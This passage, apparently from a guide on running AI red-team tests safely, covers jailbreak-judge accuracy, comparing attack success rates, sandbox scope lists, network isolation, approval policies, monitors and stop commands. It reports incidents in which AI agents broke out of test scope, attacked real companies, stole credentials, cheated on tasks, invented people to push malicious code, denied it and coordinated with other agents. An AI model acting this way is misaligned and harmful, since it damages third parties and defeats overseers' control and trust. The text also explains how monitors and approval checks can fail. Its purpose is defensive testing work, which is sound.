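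*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated judges with about 6,600 human labels and found that their average accuracy was only slightly better than chance. One judge correctly labeled 45% of the outputs from Llama-3.1-8B on unmodified harmful requests and 58% of those from Gemma-27B, so its accuracy depended on the model under test. Agreement between judges wasn't a reliable sign of accuracy, since they were sometimes almost unanimous and wrong.

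Part of the difference comes from how the researchers chose the outputs. They asked people to label only outputs that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, because most of the rest were obvious refusals, and this removed the easy cases. The result is a reason to be careful about borderline responses and false successes, but it doesn't give the accuracy a team should expect across all its attempts, and it can't show how many real successes the flagging judge missed.

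The same study found that attacks can exploit a judge's errors without anyone intending it. An attack that samples thousands of responses and keeps the one with the highest score tends to find responses that the judge wrongly counts as successes. In one comparison, this kind of attack had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest once the researchers corrected for false successes. They suggest collecting several positive judgments per request instead of stopping at the first.

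In *MultiBreak* (2026), two recently released judges scored the same attacks on the same models and gave success rates about 30% apart. Published accuracy figures don't show which judge a team should trust, because the team's target and attacks will differ from those used in the published tests. Labeling a few hundred of its own transcripts would be more informative.

### Comparing rates from different papers

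Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons of attack success rates don't support the conclusions drawn from them. Two rates are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity and both measure it well.

One paper reported success rates of 89% for its own jailbreak method and 31% for an established rival. It generated one response per request with the rival but 392 with its own method, and counted a request as successful if the best response passed. An attack that works once in 100 attempts would succeed at least once in 392 about 98% of the time, so the comparison can't show which method is better per attempt.

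Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much repetition alone can achieve by sending Llama 2 each harmful request 50 times, without any jailbreak and at a very high temperature. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model, although that study used a different scorer. A new attack should therefore have to beat plain repetition with the same number of attempts.

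In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) varied the scorer and the number of attempts. They ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models, with 50 harmful requests each. For one attack, which translates the request into languages such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic, a scorer that looked only for refusal phrases counted 144 successes in 150 cases (96.0%). The count fell to four (2.7%) when a model also judged how specific and convincing each answer was. The researchers read 50 of the responses and found that 31 translated the request back into English without refusing it or giving harmful help.

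Two attacks on one model switched rank when the number of attempts changed. An attack that repeatedly rewrites the request scored 64% with up to 25 responses, while one that wraps the request in a science-fiction story scored 32% with one response. When each could use up to five responses, the story attack scored 66% and the rewriting attack 16%. The rewriting attack also had one starting point instead of five in the second comparison, so the smaller number of responses may not explain its whole drop.

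In another experiment, Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unmodified requests to Llama 2, trying each one 100 times. None had succeeded on a single attempt. After 100 attempts, the refusal-phrase scorer counted all 50 requests as successes, and the model-based scorer counted half. One researcher who read the responses informally judged about 42% of the requests successful. A refusal on the first try is therefore weak evidence of safety, but the 100% success rate is also misleading because some of the responses were incoherent.

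Using the same scorer for two targets doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks on two systems work half the time and the scorer is 80% accurate on both, yet it reports success rates of 46% for one and 60% for the other. The scorer would report 60% if it caught 90% of the successes and counted 30% of the failures as successes (45 + 15 in 100 attempts). On the other system, it might miss more successes and miscount fewer failures.

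A single successful attack is still a useful finding. Chouldechova and colleagues criticize comparisons, and accept that red-teaming often serves to show that a weakness exists. They also found that readers usually can't correct a bad comparison unless the original team logged its results in great detail. Existing logs weren't detailed enough, so they had to run their own experiments. If a tool saves every attempt in order with its score, a reader can calculate the success rate after one, five or 50 attempts and compare it with another paper's rate for the same number of attempts.

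### One model, three results

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. This measures capability, not attack success, but the scoring problem is the same.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with that harness. METR's definition of cheating covers exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended on what METR did with these attempts:

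| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks, so it wasn't a neutral compromise, and it is why the interval is so wide. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It could calculate all three because it had identified the cheating separately from the result of each task. If its records had contained only "pass" and "fail", readers would have seen one number and couldn't have learned how much it depended on the rule.

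A similar dispute could arise over the refund test. Suppose two of the six refunds went to invented customers whose parcels the order system listed as lost, and the retailer's real policy entitles such customers to a refund. The attack's success rate is 30% if those refunds count as successes, 20% if they count as failures and 22% if the testers leave them out. A replay can produce all three figures if the tool saved the ledger entries and the order records. The testers should still choose the main rule before the run, so that the results can't influence their choice.

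## Keeping a test inside its agreed scope

A tool has to block an action such as breaking into a real company's database before it takes effect, so the team must turn its written rules of engagement into limits that software enforces. METR could decide after the run how to count GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, but a team cannot undo a real break-in by changing how it scores the test.

### From written rules to a scope list

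Suppose the retailer also wants to know how an outsider could alter the delivery guide in the first place. It gives the testers a copy of its document store, and they set an attack agent with a command line to work on it. The rules allow attacks on this copy from 1 to 12 June and on nothing else. As a scope list, they might look like this:

```yaml
engagement: document-store-test
rules_of_engagement: version 3
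valid_from: 2026-06-01T08:00:00Z
valid_until: 2026-06-12T18:00:00Z
default: refuse
allow:
  - name: docs.shop.test
    address: 10.20.0.12
    port: 443
    methods: [GET, POST, PUT]   # no DELETE: other testers share this copy
limits:
  requests_per_minute: 60
  run_hours: 2
  memory_gb: 4
  disk_gb: 8
```

The most important line is `default: refuse`, which blocks every address the testers haven't listed as permitted. If they forget to list one they need, a legitimate connection fails and somebody reports it within minutes. With a list of forbidden addresses, the agent could reach any address they forgot, and they might never notice.

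Internet standards reserve names ending in ".test", so nobody can register one for a real website. But a model may recognise the ending and behave as it does in tests. A team that wants a more convincing name can register its own domain.

The list controls where the agent can connect, and other limits reduce the harm it can do once connected. For example, each run can have its own temporary credentials, with only the rights the task needs. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, many runs in its research environment shared one credential for an internal service before July 2026, and agents used it as a starting point for gaining administrator rights.

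The copy of the document store should also have its own cloud account, with no access to the retailer's other systems. If the agent becomes an administrator there, it controls only the copy. A separate account also makes it easy to cap spending.

Limits on memory, disk and running time need to be enforced from outside the sandbox, because an agent with administrator rights inside it could remove them. Inspect can also limit the number of messages and tokens in an attempt, and its cost, according to the UK AI Security Institute's tutorial.

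### One connection request, check by check

The harness calls the model and passes the model's commands to the sandbox, so the sandbox needs no route to the model provider. The agent now tries to read the delivery guide at docs.shop.test.

1. The command looks up the address of docs.shop.test. The sandbox's only name server belongs to the testers and holds only the names in the scope list. It returns 10.20.0.12.
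2. The sandbox opens a connection to that address on port 443. A firewall outside the sandbox finds the address and port in the list and directs the connection to a gateway. It drops everything else.
3. The gateway decrypts the request. It confirms that the date is within the agreed period, that GET is a permitted method and that the run has made fewer than 60 requests in the past minute.
4. The gateway adds the credential for this run. The agent never sees it, so it can't copy it into a file or a message.
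5. The document store checks what the credential permits. It belongs to an ordinary customer, who may read guides but not edit them. Finding a way around that rule is the agent's task.
6. The gateway logs the request and its decision with the run identifier, then returns the answer.

The sandbox's name server has no entry for the retailer's real website, so the agent can't look up its address there. The name server also shouldn't forward the lookup to public DNS, because the lookup would itself be traffic leaving the sandbox. If the agent skips the lookup and uses an IP address, the firewall blocks the connection. The gateway refuses DELETE requests, but some software also deletes documents in response to POST requests, so the testers still need a backup.

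Some set-ups rely on an environment variable to route programs' traffic through the gateway. A program can ignore the variable and connect directly, so the firewall has to block every route except the gateway.

### Why an instruction in the prompt is not a boundary

Instructing the agent to "attack only docs.shop.test" is much easier than setting up a firewall, and it makes attacks on anything else less likely. The agent can still attempt one, however, and without a firewall the attempt can succeed.

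Instructions can have a large effect on whether agents stay in scope. In preliminary experiments after the July intrusion, OpenAI found that models' tendency to compromise systems outside the exercise could fall to less than 1% of its earlier level when the models ran with the harness and instructions of its coding product. Because the harness changed too, the experiments don't show how much of the drop came from the instructions. Even a hundredfold reduction leaves a lot of risk in a large testing programme. If agents leave the scope in 20% of runs, a reduction of that size would cut the rate to 0.2%, or 200 runs in 100,000.

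Anthropic built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, and two newer models did so in about 30%. The models wrote that the environment was simulated, so the rates may not apply to real systems. But they are far too high for anyone to rely on a stated scope alone.

The effect of a clearer prompt also varies between models. Anthropic reran parts of its real incidents with altered evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead with its attack much less often when there were clues that the attack was unauthorised. Clearer evidence that it wasn't in a simulation didn't meaningfully change Mythos 5's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Red teams often test a new model because nobody yet knows how it will behave.

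Using a more capable model may not keep a test within scope. Anthropic's engineering team writes that such models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected ways to reach a goal, often by getting around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

The prompt should still state the scope truthfully. The harness can generate both that statement and the firewall's rules from the same scope list, so that they still match when somebody changes the scope.

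### Containers, virtual machines and separate networks

The firewall only works if the agent can't get out of the sandbox and change the firewall's rules. A container gives a program its own view of files and processes, but the program still uses the host machine's kernel, the core of its operating system. A flaw in that kernel may let the agent out. A virtual machine runs its own kernel on simulated hardware, which leaves the agent much less of the host to attack. gVisor lies between the two, with a software layer that handles most of the requests a program would otherwise make to the host's kernel.

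Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent compares these options:

| Option | Isolation | Performance cost | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system restrictions on one program | Good | Very low | Low |
| Container (Docker) | Depends on the set-up | Low | Medium |
| gVisor | Excellent if set up correctly | Medium to high | Medium |
| Virtual machine | Excellent if set up correctly | High | Medium to high |

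These are broad judgements rather than measurements, and "if set up correctly" is an important condition. An ordinary Docker container can usually reach the internet unless somebody configures its network differently. So can most virtual machines, because strong isolation from the host doesn't limit outbound traffic.

Inspect selects the type of sandbox with a single setting. Besides Docker, Inspect supports Kubernetes, which runs containers across many machines; Proxmox and Vagrant, which manage virtual machines; and Modal, a commercial cloud service. A container is probably enough for the original refund test, where the assistant can only search documents and issue refunds. The attack agent should run in a virtual machine because it can run any command it likes and is looking for weaknesses.

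A team can go further and run the whole test on a network with no outside connections. The team then has to carry in every software package and update, and run the model on its own hardware. Testing a hosted model requires one connection from the harness to the provider, so the network is no longer completely isolated.

### Scoring a sandbox

People use "sandboxed" for anything from a virtual machine to a folder that an agent can read but not change. To make the claim more precise, *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, by the blogger georgebuilds, divides a sandbox into seven layers. The last column of the table below applies them to the document-store test.

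| Layer | Question | Document-store test |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compute isolation | What separates the agent from the host? | A virtual machine |
| 2. Resource limits | Can it exhaust the processor, memory or disk? | Caps set on the host |
| 3. Filesystem boundary | What can it read, write and delete? | A fresh disk without the testers' files |
| 4. Network boundary | What can it communicate with? | The document store, through the gateway |
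| 5. Credential management | Can it see or take secrets? | The gateway adds the credential |
| 6. Action governance | Can it perform destructive operations? | The gateway refuses DELETE |
| 7. Observability and audit | Can people see what it did? | A log outside the sandbox |

Each layer gets a strength score:

- 0: nothing enforces the limit.
- 1: the limit is cooperative, and a program can ignore it. The environment variable that asks programs to use a gateway scores 1.
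- 2: separate software enforces the limit. The agent can't bypass it from inside, but an operator can reconfigure it.
- 3: the kernel enforces the limit, and nobody can undo it during the session.
- 4: the limit is structural, because the thing to protect doesn't exist inside the sandbox. A sandbox with no network device scores 4 for its network boundary.

A second number, from 0 to 3, measures how fine the control is, from an on-off switch to rules for individual resources. A product's scores form its "fingerprint". E2B, a cloud sandbox, gets 4.1 for compute isolation but 1.1 for credentials, because the agent can read them freely. The taxonomy also lists the systems a product runs on.

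According to georgebuilds, no single product covers all seven layers, and the most common combination, a strong virtual machine with an open network and readable credentials, gives a false sense of security. To fix this, georgebuilds suggests stacking products and taking the highest score at each layer. For example, adding a policy tool called Warden to E2B raises the credential score from 1.1 to 2.3.

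Taking the highest score can mislead, though. According to the scoring guide that aliathiullah republished in *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, a control enforced inside the sandbox can't be stronger than the sandbox, because an agent that breaks out escapes that control too. A credential service on another machine doesn't have this weakness.

The taxonomy appeared in March 2026, and its first version is still awaiting community review. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, notes that nearly all of the 26 product scores come from documentation instead of hands-on tests. It adds that no layer covers what happens after containment fails, or how quickly an alarm reaches a person.

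The strength scale rates kinds of mechanism. It doesn't show whether a team switched the mechanism on or whether the software has an undiscovered flaw. The taxonomy comes with a program that tests a sandbox directly, which gives better evidence than a score based on a manual.

### Checking the limits from inside

The refund test's harness tried one blocked address before its first attempt. One failed connection is weak evidence, since the address might have been offline. The testers can set up a small web server of their own on the internet and make three connections:

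| Connection | Expected result |
|---|---|
| From the sandbox to the agent's target | Works |
| From the sandbox to the testers' outside server | Fails |
| From an office computer to the same outside server | Works |

If an office computer can't reach the outside server either, a failed connection from the sandbox doesn't show that the sandbox is blocking traffic. The testers should also read the server's log, because a firewall can block replies while letting out requests, which can contain passwords.

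The harness should repeat the connection check by hostname and by IP address, over both IPv4 and IPv6, since a firewall may cover only IPv4. It should run the check from every machine in the test and not start the agent if any outside connection succeeds.

A check at the start of a run can't detect a route that opens later, for instance when an engineer changes a rule or a container restarts with default settings. Anthropic's four incidents came from runs with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, which is ample time for such a change. If the harness repeats the check every five minutes, it will catch any opening that lasts at least that long and has a 40% chance of catching one that lasts two minutes. OpenAI is adding automated programs of this kind to test regularly whether its controls work.

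### The incidents in Irregular's environments

Irregular built the environments for all four cases in which Claude attacked real systems. Each was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but the network was open. None of the prompts named the systems in scope or limited where Claude could look for the flag.

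| Model | Runs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems |
| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into third-party systems after failing to abort its task |

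The name of the fictional company in the Opus 4.7 exercise matched the domain of a real website. When Claude had trouble reaching the simulated company, it found the real website and attacked that. In all four runs, Claude eventually recognised that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. A name server under the testers' control could have pointed the name to the simulated company, but it would not have prevented the research model's scan of other targets. Blocking outbound traffic would have prevented all four incidents.

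The Mythos 5 case also harmed a company that wasn't a target. Claude's package was public for about an hour. A security company's scanner automatically installed it to check for malware, and Claude used credentials from that scanner to get into the company's systems. According to Anthropic, Claude didn't know the company existed when it uploaded the package.

Anthropic attributes the open network to a misunderstanding with Irregular and writes that neither company knew about it until July. It acknowledges that careful checks of every internet route before the tests and live monitoring during them would have helped reveal the fault sooner. Anthropic also says it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible.

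In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September, it also blamed reckless behaviour and biased reasoning by the models. These explanations are compatible. Anthropic still believes that a properly isolated network would have prevented the incidents, but a better-behaved model might also have stopped.

Irregular at first gave no cause, saying only that its investigation was continuing and that it appreciated Anthropic's transparency, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*. Its later explanation was one underlying issue in one test scenario. It isn't clear how this covers all the cases, since Anthropic describes a different fictional scenario for each of the three incidents it disclosed in July. OpenAI has said that its own incident involving Irregular was separate from the attack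 on Hugging Face, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

According to OpenAI's first disclosure of the incident (OpenAI, 2026), its agents had no direct internet access and could reach only an internal service for installing software packages. On 8 July, a day after OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations, agents used a previously unknown flaw in that service to reach the internet.

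The agents were looking for solutions to ExploitGym, the evaluation they were working on, and inferred that Hugging Face might host some. By 13 July they had run code on 41 of its production servers, gained administrator access to one of its computing clusters and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took production credentials and a limited amount of internal data. In the same incident, they used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on other companies' services. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

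Much of what the public knows about the weeks before the attack comes from OpenAI itself. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

Claude had nothing to escape from in Anthropic's incident, because the limit on internet access was never in place in Irregular's environments. Claude needed only basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. Reports often group this incident with OpenAI's as AI "escapes", though Axios corrected its article on this point. The check with an outside server would have exposed the missing limit before the first run. At OpenAI the limit existed and agents overcame it, so the same check could have passed on the morning of 8 July. A team that learns from only one of these cases might trust a vulnerable service behind a carefully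 tested firewall, or prepare for sophisticated attacks and forget to check whether the network is open.

One cause common to the incidents was that agents left the agreed scope when they couldn't solve the task within it. In two of Anthropic's cases, Claude had trouble reaching its intended target. At OpenAI, no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%). These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Before a run, testers should therefore confirm that the target responds and that at least one solution exists within the scope. If they include tasks that may be impossible, the agent needs a permitted way to give up.

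### Every reachable service is part of the boundary

OpenAI concluded that blocking an agent's direct internet access isn't enough when the agent can reach shared services, cloud infrastructure or private network links that have their own internet access. In the document-store test, the agent may have access to the document store, the name server, the gateway, a package service and the program that collects its logs. If the document store can download updates from the internet, the agent has an indirect route to the internet even when its own firewall works as intended.

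Each service the agent can reach adds risk. If each has a 2% chance of containing a flaw that the agent can find and use to get out, and the flaws are independent, the chance of at least one way out is about 4% with two services and 15% with eight. The real chances are unknown and probably rise as models improve.

For every service on the list, the testers can check which other systems it can reach, which credentials it holds and whether different runs share it. They should apply `default: refuse` to the services as well as to the sandbox. They can also remove some services. For example, the agent doesn't need a package service if the testers install the necessary packages before the run, although it then can't install a tool that nobody anticipated. If a service has to stay, giving each run its own copy prevents agents in different runs from using it to exchange messages.

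OpenAI removed the package service from the affected research environment. It now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines, with independent network controls at the sandbox and around the wider cluster. It is also adding controls to prevent a compromised service from changing its own network limits. These measures are meant to ensure that an agent that gets past one control is stopped by the next. Some of this work was still under way in August.

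### Realism without the open internet

Strict isolation can make a model look less capable than it is. A real attacker can read documentation, download tools and look up known vulnerabilities. If the model can't do any of this during the test, its developer may underestimate the danger and release it with weaker safeguards than it needs. For the same reason, developers switch off a model's usual safeguards when measuring its full ability. Anthropic has called for a broader discussion of how to weigh the realism of internet access against the risk, and the UK AI Security Institute has allowed such access in some runs.

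Much of that realism can come from replicas. The testers can give the agent an offline copy of the documentation, a fixed collection of packages and a simulated company with the same software as a real one. For high-risk tests, OpenAI now allows at most a cached internet service, and only for specific tasks. Replicas take work to build, they go out of date, and they may lack a page the agent needs.

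Convincing replicas also make it harder for models to recognise a real system. Anthropic's internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet it had found was real, and wrongly concluded that it was a complete copy. The more often models encounter realistic copies, the more reason they have to mistake a real system for one. This makes enforced limits more important, because models become less reliable at judging where they are.

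Some owners will agree to an attack on their live systems, as banks do under the ECB's framework, but their consent covers only what they own. If a retailer allows an attack on its real website, it can't consent for its payment company or for other customers of its hosting provider. The scope list has to limit the red-team agent to the website's address, and the testers need to know which other systems the site can reach.

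A team can partly measure how much isolation affects its results by running the same tasks in a bare sandbox and again with offline documentation and packages. If the success rate is clearly higher with the added material, the bare sandbox understated some of the model's ability, and the team can keep the material without opening a route to the internet. The team still won't know how much more the model would achieve with live access.

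## Supervising a test and stopping it

A team that gives an agent live internet access loses the one limit that works without supervision, so the remaining controls have to act while the test runs. In July 2026, UK AISI allowed such access without a purpose-built monitor, and its agents went on to target real people.

### The UK institute's 122 runs

UK AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), it allowed internet access so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would, and it disabled the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. This happened in nine of Claude Mythos 5's 43 runs and one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. The other five models took no such actions in 44 runs. Most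 of the 19 actions were part of one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so the number of actions is a poor estimate of how often models do this.

That agent searched GitHub and found a project that it apparently mistook for part of the exercise. It submitted a change containing malicious code and invented several people to press for its approval. An outsider warned publicly that the change contained malware. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) identifies the outsider as a student at the University of Texas at Dallas. The agent denied the accusation, then waited a few minutes before posting a supposedly independent review from a second account, so that the two comments wouldn't look coordinated. A human maintainer refused the change. Willison (2026) reproduces the institute's timeline of the run, which covers 34.5 hours.

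On the morning of 28 July, UK AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, an anonymity network. The agent was using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. The testers began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious change. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines.

The response was fast, but unauthorised activity had begun as early as 25 July. An agent that created the same accounts over an ordinary connection might not have set off the alert. UK AISI acknowledges that a monitor built to watch the evaluation could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner, and that the institute was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved.

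According to OpenAI (2026), the prompt named the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but it didn't specify what agents could do on the internet. In some runs, a configuration error led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within the rules. In others, the agent had everything it needed for the intended solution and still went out of scope.

### Five controls and what they leave in the log

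| Control | Trigger | Effect | What the log needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on time, tokens, cost or actions | A counter reaches the limit | Ends the attempt | The limit, the amount used, and any change during the run |
| Approval policy | The agent proposes a tool call | Allows, changes or refuses the call, or refers it to a person | The proposed call, the decision, who made it, and the call that ran |
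| Live monitor | An action or pattern looks out of scope | Alerts a person, and may block the call or end the run | The alarm, the reason, the monitor's version and the person's verdict |
| Stop command | A person or monitor orders a stop | Halts one run or all of them | Who ordered it, when and why, and the time of the last outgoing request |
| Clean-up | A run ends for any reason | Removes accounts, files, processes and credentials | Everything the run created, and a check that each item is gone |

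Limits are the easiest of these controls to enforce because software only has to count. In the document-store test, a limit of 60 requests a minute for two hours allows at most 7,200 requests, whatever the agent tries. But an agent can easily open a GitHub account and submit malicious code within two hours. A time limit would have shortened the institute's worst run but might not have prevented the attack.

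Since early October 2026, Inspect has refused a model call if the attempt has already used up its token or cost limit. A call that starts just below the limit can still end above it, so the team should leave some margin. The same release corrected the cost limit for calls answered by a different model from the one requested. Inspect now counts these at the price of the model that answered.

### How Inspect approves a tool call

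An approval policy decides on a tool call before it runs. In Inspect, the policy is a list of approvers, each with the tools it covers. UK AISI's *Tool Approval* describes two built-in approvers: `human` asks a person at the terminal, and `auto` always gives the same answer, normally approval. Teams can also write their own. The document-store testers might use this policy:

```yaml
approvers:
  - name: doctest/scope_check
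    tools: "bash"
  - name: human
    tools: "bash"
  - name: auto
    tools: "read_file"
```

The testers wrote `scope_check`, which compares each command with the scope list. An approver can return one of five decisions:

- **Approve.** The call runs.
- **Modify.** The call runs with different arguments.
- **Reject.** The call doesn't run, and the model receives an explanation.
- **Escalate.** The next approver on the list decides.
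- **Terminate.** The whole attempt ends.

`scope_check` approves a command to download a guide from docs.shop.test and rejects a command that contains an outside address. If the agent wants to run a script it has just written, the command may be only `python3 step4.py`. This contains no address, so `scope_check` escalates to a person, who has to open the script to make a sensible decision. Inspect approves `read_file` calls automatically and rejects calls to any tool that the policy doesn't mention.

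Many teams test a finished agent that executes its own tools, such as a commercial coding agent. Inspect can't intercept those tools directly, so it checks the tool calls in each model response before passing the response to the agent. If an approver rejects one call, Inspect discards all the calls in that response and prompts the model to try again. After three rejected responses in a row, Inspect ends the attempt.

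The log is weaker evidence of what such agents did. An approval shows that Inspect permitted a call, but the call may not have run if a later one in the same response failed the check. The log omits decisions by `auto`. To find out what an agent did, the testers also need the gateway's log or the document store's.

### When the check looks at the wrong name

Inspect's release of 31 October 2026 fixed a fault in how it applied approval policies to tools that these agents call from inside the sandbox but that run outside it. According to UK AISI's changelog, Inspect now applies the policies based on the tool that actually runs, whatever name the agent declared for it.

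Suppose the retailer's policy sends calls to `delete_document` to a person for review and approves calls to `read_notes` automatically, but the agent's software presents the deletion tool to the model as `read_notes`. A check that relies on the declared name approves the call, and the harness deletes a document. The log would then contain an approval for reading notes. This can happen by accident, since agent software may rename tools for unrelated reasons.

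UK AISI had fixed two related faults in Inspect earlier that month. When an approver chose to modify a tool call but supplied no modified version, Inspect ran the original call. Tools that a model provider ran on a remote server during its own processing also ran without approval, even when an approval policy was active. Inspect now refuses to use such servers under an approval policy.

Any of these three faults could allow an unapproved action even when the policy file is correct. Before a run, testers can have a scripted agent call a harmless but forbidden tool under a permitted name, then check at the tool itself that it did not run. They should repeat the test after every update.

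### Too many alarms

Suppose a campaign has 500 runs with 80 tool calls each, or 40,000 calls. At ten seconds per call, a person would take about 111 hours to approve them all. The team therefore uses an automated monitor, either a set of rules or a language model, to compare each action with the scope.

If one call in 10,000 is out of scope, four calls matter. The monitor catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

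- True alarms: 4 × 0.95 = 3.8
- False alarms: 39,996 × 0.01 ≈ 400
- Total: about 404, of which 0.9% are true

Reviewing the alarms at two minutes each takes about 13 and a half hours. If the monitor's errors are independent, it also has a 19% chance of missing at least one of the four. For half of the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in 10,000.

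A reviewer who dismisses every alarm unread will be right 99% of the time, so carelessness is hard to notice. Anthropic found a similar problem in its training programme. Human reviewers had dismissed some warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use longer.

A monitor that ends the run at every alarm needs a far lower false-alarm rate. If it wrongly flags 1% of calls, an 80-call run has a 45% chance (0.99⁸⁰) of finishing without a false alarm, so the monitor would wrongly end about 275 of the 500 runs. To wrongly end fewer than 1% of runs, it could wrongly flag only about one call in 8,000.

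Hard limits reduce the number of calls that need judgement. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a model that reviews only those requests from the coding agent Codex that would otherwise wait for a person, such as a connection the sandbox has blocked or an edit outside the permitted folders. It doesn't check routine commands inside the sandbox. Suppose 2% of the 40,000 calls, or 800, would exceed the limits, and all four serious ones are among them. The same monitor would then raise about 12 alarms, a third of them true, and a person could review them in 24 minutes.

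This works only if dangerous actions cross a limit. In the institute's runs, the sandbox allowed access to the whole internet, so opening a fake GitHub account would have counted as routine.

Teams can also grade actions by severity. OpenAI's developer guidance recommends refusing some actions outright, including connecting to out-of-scope hosts, stealing credentials and making destructive changes. Ambiguous or high-risk actions should wait for a person to review them. If the review times out or becomes unavailable, OpenAI advises against going ahead with the action. Otherwise, an agent could act without approval whenever a reviewer failed to respond.

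The same grading can apply to alarms. If 24 of the 404 are severe, a person can read those immediately and a random tenth of the other 380 at the end of the day. That makes 62 alarms and about two hours of work. However, if the monitor grades a real violation as minor, there is only a one-in-ten chance that a person will read the alarm.

A live monitor, like a model that reviews saved logs, can be manipulated by instructions hidden in the agent's text. UK AISI's *Control Channel* explains that Inspect's commands for watching a live run therefore show only metadata, such as times, token counts and tool names, unless the user requests the content. A monitoring model that never requests the content is safe from hidden instructions, but it can see only that the agent used `bash`, not that the command created a false identity. A monitor with access to the content could be allowed to stop a run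 but not to approve a call.

### A stop command that the agent can't reach

With Inspect, an operator can control a test from a second terminal on the same machine. The connection isn't reachable over the network or by the machine's other users, so to use it, a sandboxed agent would have to break out and get into the operator's account. Whoever is on call at night also needs a way to log in to that machine.

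The commands differ in what they do to attempts already under way:

| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| `task pause` | Starts no new work, and lets running attempts continue |
| `task pause --now` | Also holds each running attempt at its next model call |
| `task drain` | Starts no new attempts, and lets running ones finish |
| `task cancel` | Interrupts running attempts and keeps their transcripts |

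If the document-store agent has just started a 20-minute scan of outside addresses, `cancel` is the right command to stop it. `pause --now` prevents the agent's next decision but lets the scan continue, and `drain` lets the whole attempt finish, which could take hours. UK AISI warns that some tools may not respond to `cancel`, in which case the operator has to kill the harness process.

Even that may leave a command running in the sandbox. In an emergency, it seems safest to close the gateway first, because that cuts the agent's connections whatever the sandbox is doing. The operator can then cancel the attempts, save a copy of the virtual machine as evidence and shut it down. The team can rehearse this with a harmless program that sends a request every second to the testers' own outside server. The server's log shows how long requests kept arriving after the order to stop.

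Stopping a run can also distort the success rate. When an operator cancels a single attempt, Inspect by default scores the work done so far, so an interrupted attack may enter the results as a failure. The operator can instead record the attempt as cancelled, without a score.

### Cleaning up between runs

One of the institute's agents left public messages on GitHub, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts and files. Later agents found and used them. GPT-5.6 Sol also reused a GitHub token (a code that gives access to an account) that another developer's model had left in public view.

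Testers need to clean up after each run instead of waiting for the end of the campaign. Otherwise tools left by one run can be used in the next, and a success rate that treats the runs as independent is wrong.

Deleting the sandbox removes its files and processes, provided the software deletes everything. Until a release in early October, Inspect's clean-up command for Docker could leave custom networks behind. That release also fixed a problem with stopping programs. Operating systems reuse process ID numbers, so a command to kill a program that had already finished could have killed an unrelated one that had since received its number.

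Accounts that the agent opens on other companies' services still exist after the sandbox is deleted. The harness can revoke the credentials it issued for a run, but it cannot close those accounts. Testers can look for them by searching the gateway's log for registrations, uploads and newly issued keys. They should save that evidence before deleting anything, and afterwards try each account and credential to confirm that it no longer works.

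### When the agent reaches a third party

If the agent reaches a system that the retailer doesn't own, the rules of engagement should require the testers to stop and tell the owner, whether or not the retailer consents, since the retailer may prefer to keep the matter quiet. The law may also require notice, depending on the country and what the agent accessed.

As in Anthropic's incidents, an organisation affected by a test may have no way of finding out unless the testers notify it. A useful notice gives the times, the addresses and accounts the agent used, what it read or changed, and which passwords to replace. The testers can prepare the form and the list of contacts before the engagement. They shouldn't delay the notice until they understand why the agent acted as it did, because the recipient can replace a stolen password without knowing that.

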